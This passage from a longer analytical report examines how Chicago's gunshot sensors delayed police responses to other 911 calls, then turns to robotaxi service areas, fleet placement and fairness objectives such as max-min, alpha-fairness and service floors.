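Twelve of Chicago's 22 police districts got sensors between January 2017 and May 2018, starting with the most violent, and the other ten never did. Topper and Ferrazares could therefore compare how dispatch times changed in a district that had just gotten sensors and in districts without them over the same period. If dispatch slowed by 60 seconds in the first district and by 10 seconds in the others, the estimated effect would be 50 seconds. They used nearly 3.6 million Priority 1 calls from 2016 to 2022, excluding the alerts, and adjusted for the type of call and the time of day.

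| | Average | Added by sensors | Added on days with more officers | Added on days with fewer officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to dispatch | 4 min 42 s | 64 s (23%) | 35 s | 85 s |
| Call to arrival | 12 min 51 s | 103 s (13%) | 60 s | 138 s |

The estimates are imprecise because there were only 22 districts, and the dispatch delay could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 seconds to 1 minute 50 seconds. But the pattern of delays fits the queueing explanation well. Delays were larger when fewer officers were on duty. Arrivals were nearly three minutes later on the 3 p.m. to 11 p.m. shift, but hardly later on the day shift, when there were far fewer alerts.

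The delays reduced the share of calls that led to an arrest by 9 percent, or about one fewer arrest for every 440 calls. Police also arrived 69 seconds later at medical emergencies. Ambulance crews wait for the police if a scene may be dangerous, so this can add to the ambulance delays that some neighborhoods already face.

These figures come from an August 2024 draft. In the July 2026 journal version, *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026), dispatch is 22 percent slower, arrival is 13 percent later and arrests are down 9 percent. The published figures are for calls unrelated to gunfire, so dispatchers merging gunshot calls with alerts doesn't explain the delay. The versions differ on gun-related arrests. The 2024 draft found no clear change, but according to an abstract on Ferrazares' website, the sensors increased them.

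### What could undermine the estimate

The comparison works only if response times in the two groups of districts would have followed the same trend without the sensors. The city put sensors in the most violent districts first, after shootings surged in 2016, so response times there could have been getting longer anyway. Topper and Ferrazares found no sign of this in the year before each district got its sensors. However, the delays took several months to appear, which makes other causes harder to rule out. When the researchers dropped the ten districts that never had sensors, the estimates still showed delays but were too imprecise to rule out no effect. The result therefore depends heavily on comparing the South and West Sides with less violent parts of the city.

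The police also opened the support centers, on average about two and a half months before they introduced the sensors in the same district. In one district, the two changes came three days apart. Adjusting for the centers made the estimated delays slightly larger, but the effects of changes so close together are hard to separate.

Arrival times are the weakest part of the data because officers often don't record them. The draft has no arrival time for about 45 percent of its Priority 1 calls. The Chicago inspector general's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026) found that only 49.3 percent of all 6.5 million calls dispatched from 2017 to 2021 had an arrival time. Officers may have skipped the step more often when they were rushed. If so, the true delay would be larger than the estimate. Dispatch times are complete, so the 23 percent figure for dispatch is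 more reliable than the 13 percent figure for arrival.

A second calculation in the draft suggests a smaller effect. Among districts that already had sensors, each extra alert in a day was associated with delays of 6 seconds in dispatch and 8 seconds in arrival. These districts averaged six alerts a day, so the total delays would be about 37 seconds for dispatch and 48 for arrival, roughly half the main estimates. Even these figures could be too high, since days with more gunfire are probably busier in other ways. The sensors very likely slowed other calls, but the delay in dispatch may have been closer to half a minute than to a full minute.

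### After the sensors went off

Mayor Brandon Johnson let the contract lapse, and the sensors stopped sending alerts on September 23, 2024 (Type Investigations, 2024). If alerts had been delaying responses to other calls, those responses should then have sped up. In May 2026, the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reported that in police beats (small patrol areas within a district) that used to have sensors, the average response to Priority 1 calls other than gunshots was 4.2 minutes faster in the six months after the shutdown than in the six months before.

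In its rebuttal, *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, SoundThinking points out that responses also got about two minutes faster in beats that had never had sensors, so at most 2.2 of the 4.2 minutes could be due to the shutdown. The company also objects that the "before" months were mostly summer and the "after" months mostly winter, when there is less crime, and that the South and West Sides are too different from the rest of the city to compare.

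The objection about seasons is a good one, but the project also compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025. Responses got 2.36 minutes faster in the former sensor beats and 1.10 minutes faster elsewhere, a difference of about 1.3 minutes. SoundThinking had said a year-on-year comparison would show almost no effect. The 1.3-minute difference is close to the 1.7 minutes that Topper and Ferrazares estimated the sensors had added.

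The monthly figures in SoundThinking's rebuttal are more damaging. The former sensor beats had already caught up with the others by July, two months before the shutdown, and didn't pull far ahead until December. Because the extra work ended overnight, most of the benefit should have appeared in October. Violent crime in these beats also fell by about 11 percent, which would have freed officers with or without sensors. And if officers began recording their arrivals more diligently, as the inspector general had urged, that alone could have changed the averages.

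The project's leader, the sociologist Rob Vargas, at first claimed more than this evidence supports. He told WTTW News that ShotSpotter had clearly wasted officers' time (*CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides*, 2026). In June he was more careful, telling the city council, "I'm not telling you that turning ShotSpotter off produced these numbers" (WBBM Newsradio, *ShotSpotter study author breaks down data for City Council*). The shutdown therefore only weakly supports the earlier study, although a large slowdown after September 2024 would have counted against it.

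SoundThinking's other main complaint is that the analysis left out gunshot calls, which the sensors were meant to help police answer faster. Vargas said police records didn't always distinguish alerts from 911 calls. Leaving out gunshot calls makes sense for studying the effect on other emergency calls, but it means the analysis can't show whether Chicago is better off without the system.

### Shootings that nobody reports

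The case for the sensors is that they get police to gunfire sooner, and sometimes to gunfire they would never have heard about. In Kansas City, alerts came an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same incident (Piza 2024, *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*). Officers in both Kansas City and Chicago also stopped their cars closer to the reported gunfire when responding to an alert. The time saved in Chicago is less certain. South Side Weekly reports that officers reached alerts more than two minutes faster than 911 calls according to their own logs, but a study that tracked their cars by satellite found a difference of only about ten seconds.

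SoundThinking cites an estimate that only 12 percent of gunfire in Washington and Oakland leads to a 911 call. The estimate relies on ShotSpotter's own detections, so every false alarm counts as a shooting that nobody reported. The true share is probably still low, but shootings that hurt people are much more likely to draw a call. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* found that during a pilot in Durham, North Carolina, 911 callers reported 50 of 52 serious incidents and the sensors detected 26, so there were at most two that only the sensors detected.

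Early one morning in August 2026, someone shot a man in Altgeld Gardens, a Chicago housing complex that used to have gunshot sensors, and nobody called 911. Officers stationed nearby heard the shots and found him about five minutes later, as Hecke (2026) reported in *17-minute search for shooting victim renews questions about mayor's ShotSpotter decision*. If they had been elsewhere, finding him might have taken much longer.

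It is unclear whether the sensors save many lives. SoundThinking cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab analysis that compared shootings on either side of district boundaries. The Crime Lab, which is separate from Vargas's group, estimated a roughly three in four chance that the system was saving about 85 lives a year. However, Piza found no reduction in fatal shootings in Chicago or Kansas City.

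Peter Chico, a former police officer who represents the 10th Ward on the Southeast Side, wants the system back. After the shutdown, police responded to other urgent calls an average of 8.5 minutes faster in six of the ward's eight beats, but he told WTTW News that this would not change his mind. "What about when there are no calls?" he asked. Chicago voters also overwhelmingly backed a referendum on resuming gunshot detection in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*.

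### Why the delay stays in the same districts

Chicago put the sensors where gun crime was highest. Piza found that the area they covered had about twice the nonwhite population of the rest of the city and a poverty rate about 50 percent higher. Gunfire there was reported sooner, but residents also faced most of the delays to other emergency calls, because Chicago's dispatchers rarely send officers outside their own district. An alert on the South Side leaves fewer officers for other callers nearby without reducing the number on the North Side. Topper and Ferrazares found no clear delay in neighboring districts, though their estimate does not rule out one of nearly a minute.

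The sensors alerted dispatchers to gunfire in the street automatically, while someone still had to call to report a beating indoors. Because the alerts and these calls had the same priority, the alerts took a growing share of officers' time. In an earlier version of the study, Topper reported that arrests on domestic battery calls fell by 14 percent.

Chicago could have ranked alerts with no matching 911 call below calls from people in danger. Those callers would have waited less time, but victims of shootings that nobody called in would sometimes have waited longer. The city could also have sent fewer officers to each alert, at some risk to the officers.

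The other remedy is more staff. VerBruggen (2025), in a broadly favorable report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, says that departments should first check whether they can handle the extra calls. Topper and Ferrazares calculate that Chicago would need 36 percent more officers to offset the delays. That seems far too many, because the alerts used only about 6 of the nearly 1,300 officer-hours worked in a district each day. The calculation relies on how response times varied with the number of officers on duty. Commanders may put more officers on duty when they expect a busy day, which would make extra staff look less useful than they are. Adding a few cars reserved for emergency calls in the evening might prevent most of the delay.

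In October 2026 the mayor announced a test of a new gunshot detection system in six South and West Side districts (WTTW News, *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System*, 2026). The city has since said it is changing that plan, and on November 18 the council gave the city's procurement chief 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, 2026). The city's specifications had called for sensors across all of Chicago. Citywide sensors would add work in every district, but most of it would still fall on officers on the South and West Sides, where there is more gunfire to detect.

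## What changes when one operator controls every vehicle?

A police dispatcher can order a car to a call, but ride-hailing companies mostly can't order their drivers to accept a trip or to wait in a particular district. A company that runs robotaxis, or driverless taxis, can do both. No driver turns down a rider because of race or destination, or leaves a quiet neighborhood to find more work downtown. Who gets service then depends on the operator's map, fleet size and objective function.

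### One decision instead of thousands

Refusals by individual drivers rarely cut off a neighborhood. Suppose 20 drivers are close enough to take a trip, and each has only a 10 percent chance of accepting it because of where it starts. All 20 will decline about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰), so about 88 percent of riders still get a car after some delay. A robotaxi operator decides for its whole fleet whether to serve the neighborhood, so either nobody there gets a ride or no trip is refused because of where it starts.

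Where drivers wait probably matters more than whom they refuse, as the Chicago simulation suggested. A robotaxi operator decides directly where its idle cars wait. In the earlier example with 16 vehicles and two zones, it could keep eight vehicles in each zone. Riders in both zones would then wait 4.2 minutes, instead of 3.3 in the busy zone and 6.9 in the quiet one. Independent drivers would soon undo the even split, because those in the busy zone would get nine times as many requests.

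### Where robotaxis run in late 2026

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, served 14 American cities by early September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The company doesn't publish exact fleet sizes, but *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) relays a breakdown by Bloomberg. Dividing the number of cars by area gives a rough idea of how thinly Waymo spreads them.

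| | Robotaxis | Service area (square miles) | Robotaxis per square mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | More than 900 | More than 120 | About 7.5 |
| San Francisco | More than 1,200 | More than 330 | About 3.6 |
| Miami | More than 200 | 100 | About 2 |
| Phoenix | More than 500 | 350 | About 1.4 |
| Orlando | More than 50 | 60 | About 0.8 |

If the same share of cars were idle everywhere, the nearest idle car would be about 2.3 times as far away in Phoenix as in Los Angeles under the square-root law. Riders in a large service area can therefore face long waits.

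In late October, Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas in five metropolitan areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). In Los Angeles, service now extends down the coast through Manhattan Beach and Redondo Beach to Torrance. In San Diego, the service area grew by 80 percent to include La Jolla, Clairemont and University City (The Korea Daily, *Waymo San Diego*, 2026). If the number of idle cars in San Diego stayed the same, the nearest one would be about 34 percent farther away on average, but Waymo may also have added cars.

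Manhattan Beach and La Jolla are wealthy, but a few examples can't show whether the company favors rich areas. A fair test would compare the people just inside each service boundary with those just outside it, and repeat the comparison after each expansion.

A service boundary also blocks trips that cross it. If the service area covered 60 percent of the places people travel between, and trips connected those places at random, only 36 percent of trips would start and end inside it. The true share would be higher because many trips are short, but someone who lives inside the area may still be unable to ride to a job outside it.

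In California, two state agencies must approve a larger service area, and they examine safety. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether the cars would pose an unreasonable risk on the new roads. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then review the company's passenger safety plan. The DMV approved Waymo's latest expansion in November 2025 and CPUC staff approved it in August 2026, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

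San Diego's transit agency objected that cities and counties should have a say in whether robotaxis come to their communities. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission ruled this outside the scope of their review because the commission had already settled the question and any change belonged in a separate rulemaking. The expansion had 29 supporters, including groups for blind people, and many of the 29 expected it to help people with disabilities, older people or residents with low incomes.

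### What California's records leave out

The state collects data that could show whether those benefits reach poorer neighborhoods. A draft of the CPUC's rules for paid robotaxi service called for quarterly figures on pickup and drop-off locations, accessible rides and service to disadvantaged communities. After the commission adopted its decision, Streetsblog (2020) noted that companies could ask to keep some data confidential. Waymo did so, and in August 2026 the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page still listed the company's confidentiality claims as under review, including some about reports from 2022.

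The public version of Waymo's third-quarter 2026 report omits the number of trips in each census tract, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The report lists 6,298 tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 in five, but Hubbard notes that this is the area Waymo reports on, which may be much larger than the area where people took rides. Waymo had said it would expand gradually.

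Outsiders therefore can't use these reports to tell whether disadvantaged tracts get fewer trips, let alone whether people there wait longer or pay more. Even the "waiting time" that companies report in the state's separate pilot program is the time a car spends between passengers. To measure service gaps, researchers would need riders' waits, prices and failed requests for each tract. The regulator is better able to measure these gaps because companies with full permits must give it trip-level data with ZIP codes and census tracts, according to a later CPUC document.

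Figures on empty driving in California are public only for the whole state. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles there in the third quarter, and 47.9 percent of those miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent in the second quarter. That is about 3.9 empty miles per ride, up from about 2.8. Streetsblog (2026) reported on an earlier study that put the empty share at roughly 45 percent, close to that of ordinary taxis.

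Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand over the summer, that Waymo may have been preparing new territory, or that cars were badly placed after a two-month halt to freeway driving. Careless matching could also add empty miles, and so could better service in quiet districts, because cars that drop riders downtown have to return without passengers. A statewide total of empty miles doesn't show how much each cause contributed, and an operator under pressure to reduce it might start by withdrawing from the districts with the fewest requests.

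In the absence of measured waits, models offer some reason for optimism. UC ITS's *Robo-taxis Are Likely to Increase Job Accessibility, especially Among Low-Income Households*, a University of California policy brief, estimates how much a new way to commute would be worth to different workers. It uses a measure called the logsum:

access = ln(e^V₁ + e^V₂ + …)

Here each V is the value of one way of reaching one job, minus the time and money it takes. Someone with one option gains ln 2, or 0.69, from a second that is equally good, while someone with four equally good options gains only 0.22 from a fifth. People with few ways to get to work therefore gain most, if the robotaxi serves their street at a price they can afford.

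The Streetsblog opinion piece *AVs Can Do More* argues that in practice robotaxis serve people who already have several ways to get around. It favors using driverless technology for buses on sparse routes, where drivers' wages are a large part of the cost. Its description of robotaxi areas as "narrow" corridors fits poorly with service areas of more than 300 square miles. It is fair to ask whether the riders had good alternatives, but the redacted reports don't show this.

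### Riders whom the vehicle excludes

The choice of vehicle can exclude people who live well inside the service area. If only one robotaxi in 25 can carry someone in a wheelchair, the nearest suitable car is five times as far away as the nearest car of any kind, by the square-root law. A human driver can sometimes fold a wheelchair and lift it into the trunk, but a driverless car has nobody to help. Dispatch software can send the accessible cars where people need them, but it can't make up for a shortage if the operator bought too few.

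Streetsblog reported at the time that the 2020 decision set no specific accessibility standards. But California's pilot program does require companies to count requests for wheelchair-accessible rides, including those that failed because no suitable vehicle was available. This count is an unusually direct measure of unmet demand, although it omits people who have stopped requesting rides.

Blind riders may benefit sooner than wheelchair users. At a July 2026 hearing in Washington, D.C., a guide-dog user estimated that Uber and Lyft drivers refused about half of her ride requests (Kagan-Kans 2026, *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people*). One person's estimate is weak evidence of the average, but a driverless car has no driver to object to a dog. The same fleet could therefore end refusals of riders with guide dogs and still leave wheelchair users with hardly any cars.

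### Which streets would a profitable map include?

Li and Zardini (2026), in *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?*, model an operator that chooses its streets and its passengers' routes together. Preparing street *e* for driverless cars costs *b*, driving along it takes time *T*, and each passenger carried along it earns a profit β. The operator sets *x* to 1 if it prepares the street and 0 if it doesn't, and *y* is the number of passengers it carries there. It then solves

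maximize Σ βy, with Σ bx ≤ budget, Σ Ty ≤ fleet hours, and y ≤ street capacity × x

Under the last condition, nobody can travel on a street the operator hasn't prepared. The operator can serve any part of the demand and incurs no penalty for leaving people out.

Li and Zardini calculated the most profitable network for Manhattan using taxi trips from May 2024, about 200,000 a day, with a preparation budget of $600,000 and 16,000 vehicle-hours. It left out some local streets. They repeated the calculation for each of the month's 31 days and got nearly the same network. Of the street segments that appeared at least once, more than 90 percent appeared on more than 25 days. This stability helps a company plan, but it also means that residents of an omitted street could remain without service indefinitely.

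Planning for uncertain demand could make this worse. In one version of the model, the operator replaces the expected demand for each route with the lowest plausible demand. This would usually discount quiet routes more, because small counts usually vary more in proportion to their size. Suppose a busy route usually has 100 trips but could have as few as 80, and a quiet one usually has 9 but could have as few as 3. The operator would plan for 80 and 3, cutting the busy route's demand by a fifth and the quiet route's by two-thirds.

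The model also shows why a regulator shouldn't judge an operator by its map alone. An operator with a small fleet gains little profit from preparing more streets because it doesn't have enough cars to use them. However, Li and Zardini don't model riders' waits or empty repositioning trips, and they study Manhattan, which is dense almost everywhere. Across a whole metropolitan area, an operator's map could leave out far more than a few side streets.

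### Planning for people with long commutes

A public authority could give the same fleet a different objective. Ganassoli, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *Justice-informed Planning of Intermodal Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems under Operational Constraints*, modeled about 446,000 daily commuters within Manhattan who could use 24,000 robotaxis, the subway, bicycles or their feet. Their first plan minimizes average travel time. Their second aims for sufficient access, which they define as a commute of no more than 20 minutes:

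insufficiency = average of (minutes over 20)²

A commute under 20 minutes counts as zero. Minutes over 20 are squared, so one person who is 10 minutes over counts as much as four people who are each 5 minutes over. The plan therefore concentrates on the longest commutes.

| | Average commute | Insufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average travel time | 14.26 min | 8.51 |
| Sufficient access | 14.63 min | 6.69 |
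| Sufficient access, free subway | Not given | 0.66 |
| Sufficient access, everything free | 12.35 min | 0.34 |

Changing the routing objective reduced insufficiency by about a fifth and lengthened the average commute by 22 seconds. Making the subway free then removed 90 percent of the remaining insufficiency. Fares mattered much more than the routing objective because the model keeps each group's travel costs within a daily budget, so no routing plan can include robotaxi rides that people can't afford.

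The model assumes that commuters follow the plan, and it averages the times of everyone making the same journey. Some commuters might have to take a slow route so that others can take a fast one. Ganassoli and colleagues suggest that people could take turns, which is possible for a daily commute but would be hard to arrange for a trip to hospital.

### Delays after the car sets off

A central operator also chooses each car's route, which matters if robotaxis ever make up much of a city's traffic. In *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (July 2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues examined who gets delayed when thousands of driverless cars share the streets of Manhattan, Chicago or San Francisco. They simulated trips drawn from taxi records, and each car either moves along one street segment at a time or waits if the way ahead is full.

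They divide each trip's actual travel time by the time it would take on empty streets and call the result its slowdown. A trip that takes 20 minutes instead of 10 has a slowdown of 2. Short and long trips can have different slowdowns for reasons unrelated to neighborhood, since a two-minute wait hardly affects a long trip but can double a short one. Hu and colleagues therefore sort trips into ten equal groups by their empty-street time and subtract the group's average slowdown from each trip's own:

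residual = trip's slowdown − average slowdown of trips of similar length

They average the residuals for all trips that start in the same taxi zone and define spatial inequity as the standard deviation of those averages. For example, if three zones average +0.6, 0 and −0.6, spatial inequity is 0.49. They then repeat the calculation with trips grouped by destination. Every zone counts equally, however many trips it has.

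Spatial inequity grew with the number of cars in all three cities. On nearly empty streets, every trip takes close to its minimum time, so there is little delay to distribute unequally. As traffic builds, queues form at bottlenecks and delay trips from nearby zones most. Part of the growth comes from how the measure works. If every delay doubled, spatial inequity would double too, even though each zone's share of the delay would stay the same.

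The gaps were consistently larger by origin than by destination, but the design of the test may explain much of this. All the trips start at the same moment, so cars leaving a popular area crowd its streets, then spread out before they near their destinations. In a real city, requests arrive throughout the day, so the difference between origins and destinations could be much smaller.

Hu and colleagues also tested a remedy called SPARE. At regular intervals, it reroutes a limited number of cars, choosing those that have lost the most time. It penalizes routes through intersections where cars have recently waited. The table compares SPARE with the existing method it builds on when the number of trips equals the number of intersections in the network.

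| | Extra travel time, existing method | Extra travel time, SPARE | Spatial inequity by origin, existing method | Spatial inequity by origin, SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 257% | 181% | 1.01 | 0.56 |
| Chicago | 1,463% | 1,436% | 4.54 | 4.16 |
| San Francisco | 310% | 303% | 1.23 | 1.20 |

Spatial inequity in Manhattan fell by 45 percent. The average delay there also fell by about a quarter, so the gap between zones narrowed by only about a quarter relative to that average. The improvement was 8 percent in Chicago and 3 percent in San Francisco. In Chicago, another existing method had a smaller gap between origin zones than SPARE, though with longer delays.

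In Manhattan, nearly all the benefit came from steering cars around congestion. Choosing delayed cars at random worked about as well as choosing the most delayed. A different method let delayed cars go first but kept them on the same congested routes, and it produced larger gaps than the existing method in the table.

The test is extreme. In Chicago, trips slowed by an average factor of about 17, so a 10-minute trip would take nearly three hours. More importantly, the study measures delay only after dispatch, so it leaves out the wait for a car and anyone who never gets one. It also doesn't compare zones by income or race. Congestion may hurt busy districts most, while long pickups are mainly a problem in quiet ones.

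### Easier equality or complete exclusion?

A single operator can carry out a decision to be fair, which is the strongest reason to expect fairer service from it. It can keep cars in a quiet neighborhood without persuading each driver to stay, and it has a complete record of where its cars were and which requests failed. It can also correct a mistake within days, as Amazon did when it added Roxbury to its same-day delivery area.

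But an operator that pays for its cars also has a reason to keep them out of areas with few requests. Ride-hailing companies generally don't pay drivers for time spent waiting without a request, so a driver who stays near home in an outer suburb costs them little. A robotaxi company bears the full cost of a car idle there. Driverless cars save on wages, which could make these areas cheaper to serve, but the operator may still earn more by using each car downtown.

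Competition only partly protects customers. Li and Zardini argue that customers can easily switch services, so an operator has to offer good trips to keep them. That protects the customers an operator wants, but a neighborhood that would lose money for every operator could be left out of all their service areas.

One operator's decision also applies to every car at once. When Waymo suspended freeway trips in 2026, the suspension covered its whole fleet, and freeway access returned only gradually after more than two months. Human drivers would have decided individually, and some would probably have kept taking freeway trips.

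For now, people in neighborhoods that robotaxis don't serve can usually still call an ordinary taxi or a ride-hailing driver. In Austin and Atlanta, riders get Waymo's cars through Uber, which also has human drivers. People would be more likely to lose these alternatives if robotaxis took most of the profitable downtown trips and the remaining drivers could no longer earn a living. San Diego's taxi committee warned that robotaxis would threaten the taxi trade's long-term survival. If the committee is right, some neighborhoods could lose their taxis and never get robotaxis.

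## Which objective functions would prevent systematic neglect?

An operator that controls every vehicle can keep some of them in quiet neighborhoods, but its software will do so only if the objective function rewards it. Objectives that protect quiet places usually lengthen the average wait. This loss is the price of fairness:

price of fairness = (average wait under the fairer plan ÷ lowest possible average wait) − 1

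### Why the first steps toward equality are cheap

The standard objective is the least average wait. If zone *i* sends λᵢ requests an hour and riders there wait Wᵢ minutes, the operator solves

minimize (λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂ + …) ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

In the earlier example with 16 vehicles, where the busy zone has nine times as many requests as the quiet one, this objective assigns 13 vehicles to the busy zone and 3 to the quiet one. The table shows the effect of moving more vehicles to the quiet zone.

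| Vehicles, busy and quiet | Wait, busy zone | Wait, quiet zone | Quiet wait ÷ busy wait | Average wait | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 3 | 3.33 min | 6.93 min | 2.1 | 3.69 min | – |
| 12 and 4 | 3.46 min | 6.00 min | 1.7 | 3.72 min | 0.8% |
| 11 and 5 | 3.62 min | 5.37 min | 1.5 | 3.79 min | 2.8% |
| 10 and 6 | 3.79 min | 4.90 min | 1.3 | 3.91 min | 5.9% |
| 9 and 7 | 4.00 min | 4.54 min | 1.1 | 4.05 min | 9.9% |
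| 8 and 8 | 4.24 min | 4.24 min | 1.0 | 4.24 min | 15.0% |

Compared with the 13–3 split, equalizing waits raises the average wait by 15 percent, while the 11–5 split raises it by less than 3 percent and removes about half of the gap between the zones. Under the 11–5 split, riders in the busy zone wait 17 seconds longer than under the 13–3 split, and riders in the quiet zone wait 94 seconds less.

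The first few moves from the busy zone to the quiet one add little to the average wait because, at the best split, one more vehicle would save almost the same total waiting time in either zone. Moving one vehicle therefore adds slightly more waiting time in the busy zone than it saves in the quiet one. The net loss grows with each further move, as vehicles become scarcer in the busy zone and more plentiful in the quiet one. The first move lengthens the average wait by about 2 seconds and the fifth by about 11.

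The same reasoning applies to any operator that starts with the lowest possible average wait and can move vehicles a few at a time. A parcel company that has to open a depot to reach a neighborhood can't adjust that gradually, so its first step toward equality may be expensive.

### Why a stricter time limit can leave a zone with nothing

Ambulance services often aim for the greatest coverage instead. Blanco and Gázquez (2022), in *Fairness in maximal covering location problems*, give the standard version, which dates from 1974. Each place *i* has a weight ωᵢ, such as its population, and the planner chooses a fixed number of sites to

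maximize the sum of ωᵢ over all places within reach of at least one site

The result depends heavily on the time limit. If idle vehicles lie scattered at random, as in the derivation of the square-root law, *n* vehicles reach this share of a zone's requests within *t* minutes:

share reached = 1 − exp(−π*n*t² ÷ 4*k*²)

With *k* at 12 minutes, as in the two-zone example, the best splits for coverage are:

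| Time limit | Vehicles, busy and quiet |
|---|---|
| 4 min | 16 and 0 |
| 6 min | 14 and 2 |
| 8 min | 11 and 5 |
| 10 min | 10 and 6 |

With a four-minute limit, a single vehicle in the quiet zone would reach only 8 percent of requests there, so the operator covers more requests by adding it to the busy zone. If the limit is ten minutes, the busy zone already has nearly full coverage, and extra vehicles add more coverage in the quiet zone. A city that tightens its response standard without buying more ambulances could therefore leave its quiet districts worse off.

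Blanco and Gázquez add fairness between facilities, rather than between residents, to the covering problem. Their models balance how much demand each site covers, which makes sense for schools that should have similar numbers of pupils. For ambulances, this would even out the stations' workloads but could still leave a remote village beyond the reach of every station.

### One setting from efficiency to equality

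Kenneth Rider, a member of the team whose models helped New York choose fire companies to close, wanted fire chiefs to be able to compare several objectives before choosing one. Rider's *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies in New York* (1976) does this with a single trade-off parameter, *P*. The model first gives each region enough companies for its average number of incidents, then divides the rest according to *P*. Thomas (1977), in *Application of Fire Protection Models in Urban Planning*, presents the objective as a weighted sum of travel times raised to a power. It can be written as

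minimize w₁T₁^(1/P) + w₂T₂^(1/P) + …

where Tᵢ is the average travel time in region *i* and wᵢ is a weight, such as the number of alarms. Walker (1975), in *The Deployment of Emergency Services*, explains the settings. When *P* is 1, the model minimizes average travel time. When *P* is 0, it equalizes travel times between regions, and when *P* is large, it equalizes the companies' workloads.

When *P* is one half, the model squares travel times, so one 8-minute trip counts as much as four 4-minute trips. As *P* approaches 0, the exponent becomes so large that only the slowest region matters.

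Economists use a similar family of objectives called alpha-fairness. If *u* is the benefit each person gets, the planner solves

maximize the sum of u^(1−α) ÷ (1−α), or the sum of ln *u* when α = 1

Blanco and Gázquez explain that setting α to 0 maximizes the total benefit, and setting it to 1 gives proportional fairness. As α grows without limit, the objective approaches max-min, which makes the worst outcome as good as possible.

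The two families overlap. If the benefit to a rider is the speed of service, or 1 divided by the wait, alpha-fairness with α above 1 is the same as Rider's objective with α = 1 + 1/*P*. In the two-zone example, ignoring Rider's initial allowance for workload, the settings give these splits:

| Power applied to waits | Rider's *P* | α | Vehicles, busy and quiet | Quiet wait ÷ busy wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
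| Close to 0 | Very large | Just above 1 | 14 and 2 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 13 and 3 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3 | 12 and 4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4 | 11 and 5 | 1.5 |
| Very large | Close to 0 | Very large | 8 and 8 | 1.0 |

Proportional fairness, in the top row, gives the quiet zone worse service than the ordinary least-average objective does. It allocates vehicles to each zone in proportion to its requests, which is fair to crews because it evens out their work, but not to people who live far from the nearest vehicle. A company could therefore truthfully claim to use a well-known fairness formula while widening the service gap. The meaning of α also depends on how the company measures benefit. If it counted minutes saved instead of speed, the least-average split would have an α of 0 instead of 2.

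Rider found that one value of *P* gave nearly the same allocation New York already had, and Walker reports that an intermediate value came close to the actual allocations in several cities. Fire departments had apparently been compromising between speed and equality without a formula. Green and Kolesar describe the model as a way for managers to see a range of allocations and then use their own judgment.

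According to Walker, New York also used the model in December 1974 and June 1975 to decide which regions should lose fire companies. Analysts applied the model, which cost about twenty cents a run, to fire companies in Yonkers, Wilmington, Tacoma and Jersey City, to ambulances in Washington, D.C., and to rescue vehicles in Dade County, Florida.

### Protecting the worst-served zone

The max-min objective for waits is

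minimize the largest of W₁, W₂, …

*Equity in Stochastic Healthcare Facility Location* (Shehadeh and Snyder, 2021) connects this approach with the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a distribution by how it treats the worst-off. In the two-zone example, the approach gives the same 8–8 split as equalizing waits.

Max-min can raise the average wait by much more when the quiet zone is remote. Suppose the quiet zone covers nine times the area of the busy one but still sends a tenth of all requests. With the same number of vehicles, distances there are three times as long. The least-average objective would put 11 vehicles in the busy zone and 5 in the quiet one, with waits of 3.6 and 16.1 minutes. Max-min would move nine more vehicles to the quiet zone, leaving two for the other 90 percent of requests. Waits would then be 8.5 minutes in the busy zone and 9.6 in the quiet one, and the average wait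 would rise by 77 percent.

A service floor limits this effect. The operator minimizes the average wait on condition that no zone waits longer than *L* minutes:

minimize the average wait, with Wᵢ ≤ *L* in every zone

A floor of 12 minutes would put nine vehicles in the remote zone and leave seven in the busy zone. Residents of the remote zone would wait about four minutes less than under the plan with the lowest average wait, but the average wait would rise by 8.5 percent.

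Under the square-root law, a zone needs at least (*k*/*L*)² vehicles to meet the floor. In the original example with equal areas, a six-minute floor requires four vehicles in each zone and a five-minute floor requires six. A four-minute floor requires nine in each, or 18 in total, so a fleet of 16 can't meet it. Officials can learn from a floor that they need to buy more vehicles or accept a longer wait, whereas a least-average objective always produces a plan, however bad the service in some zones.

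Floors also help when long waits drive customers away, because the number of vehicles needed to meet a floor depends on the zone's size and travel speeds rather than on how many people still request rides. The floor therefore stops longer waits and falling requests from reinforcing each other, even if trip records understate demand.

Kong, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Extended p-median problems for balancing service efficiency and equality*, propose a softer version for choosing the sites of schools and health centers. It adds a penalty for distance above a threshold:

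minimize total distance + β × total of (distance above the threshold)²

They suggest setting the threshold near the average distance *d* and β near 2*d* ÷ σ², where σ is the standard deviation of distances in the most efficient plan. Applying these settings to waits in the original two-zone example gives a 10–6 split. The penalty avoids an all-or-nothing cutoff, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a maximum wait.

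### When some requests matter more

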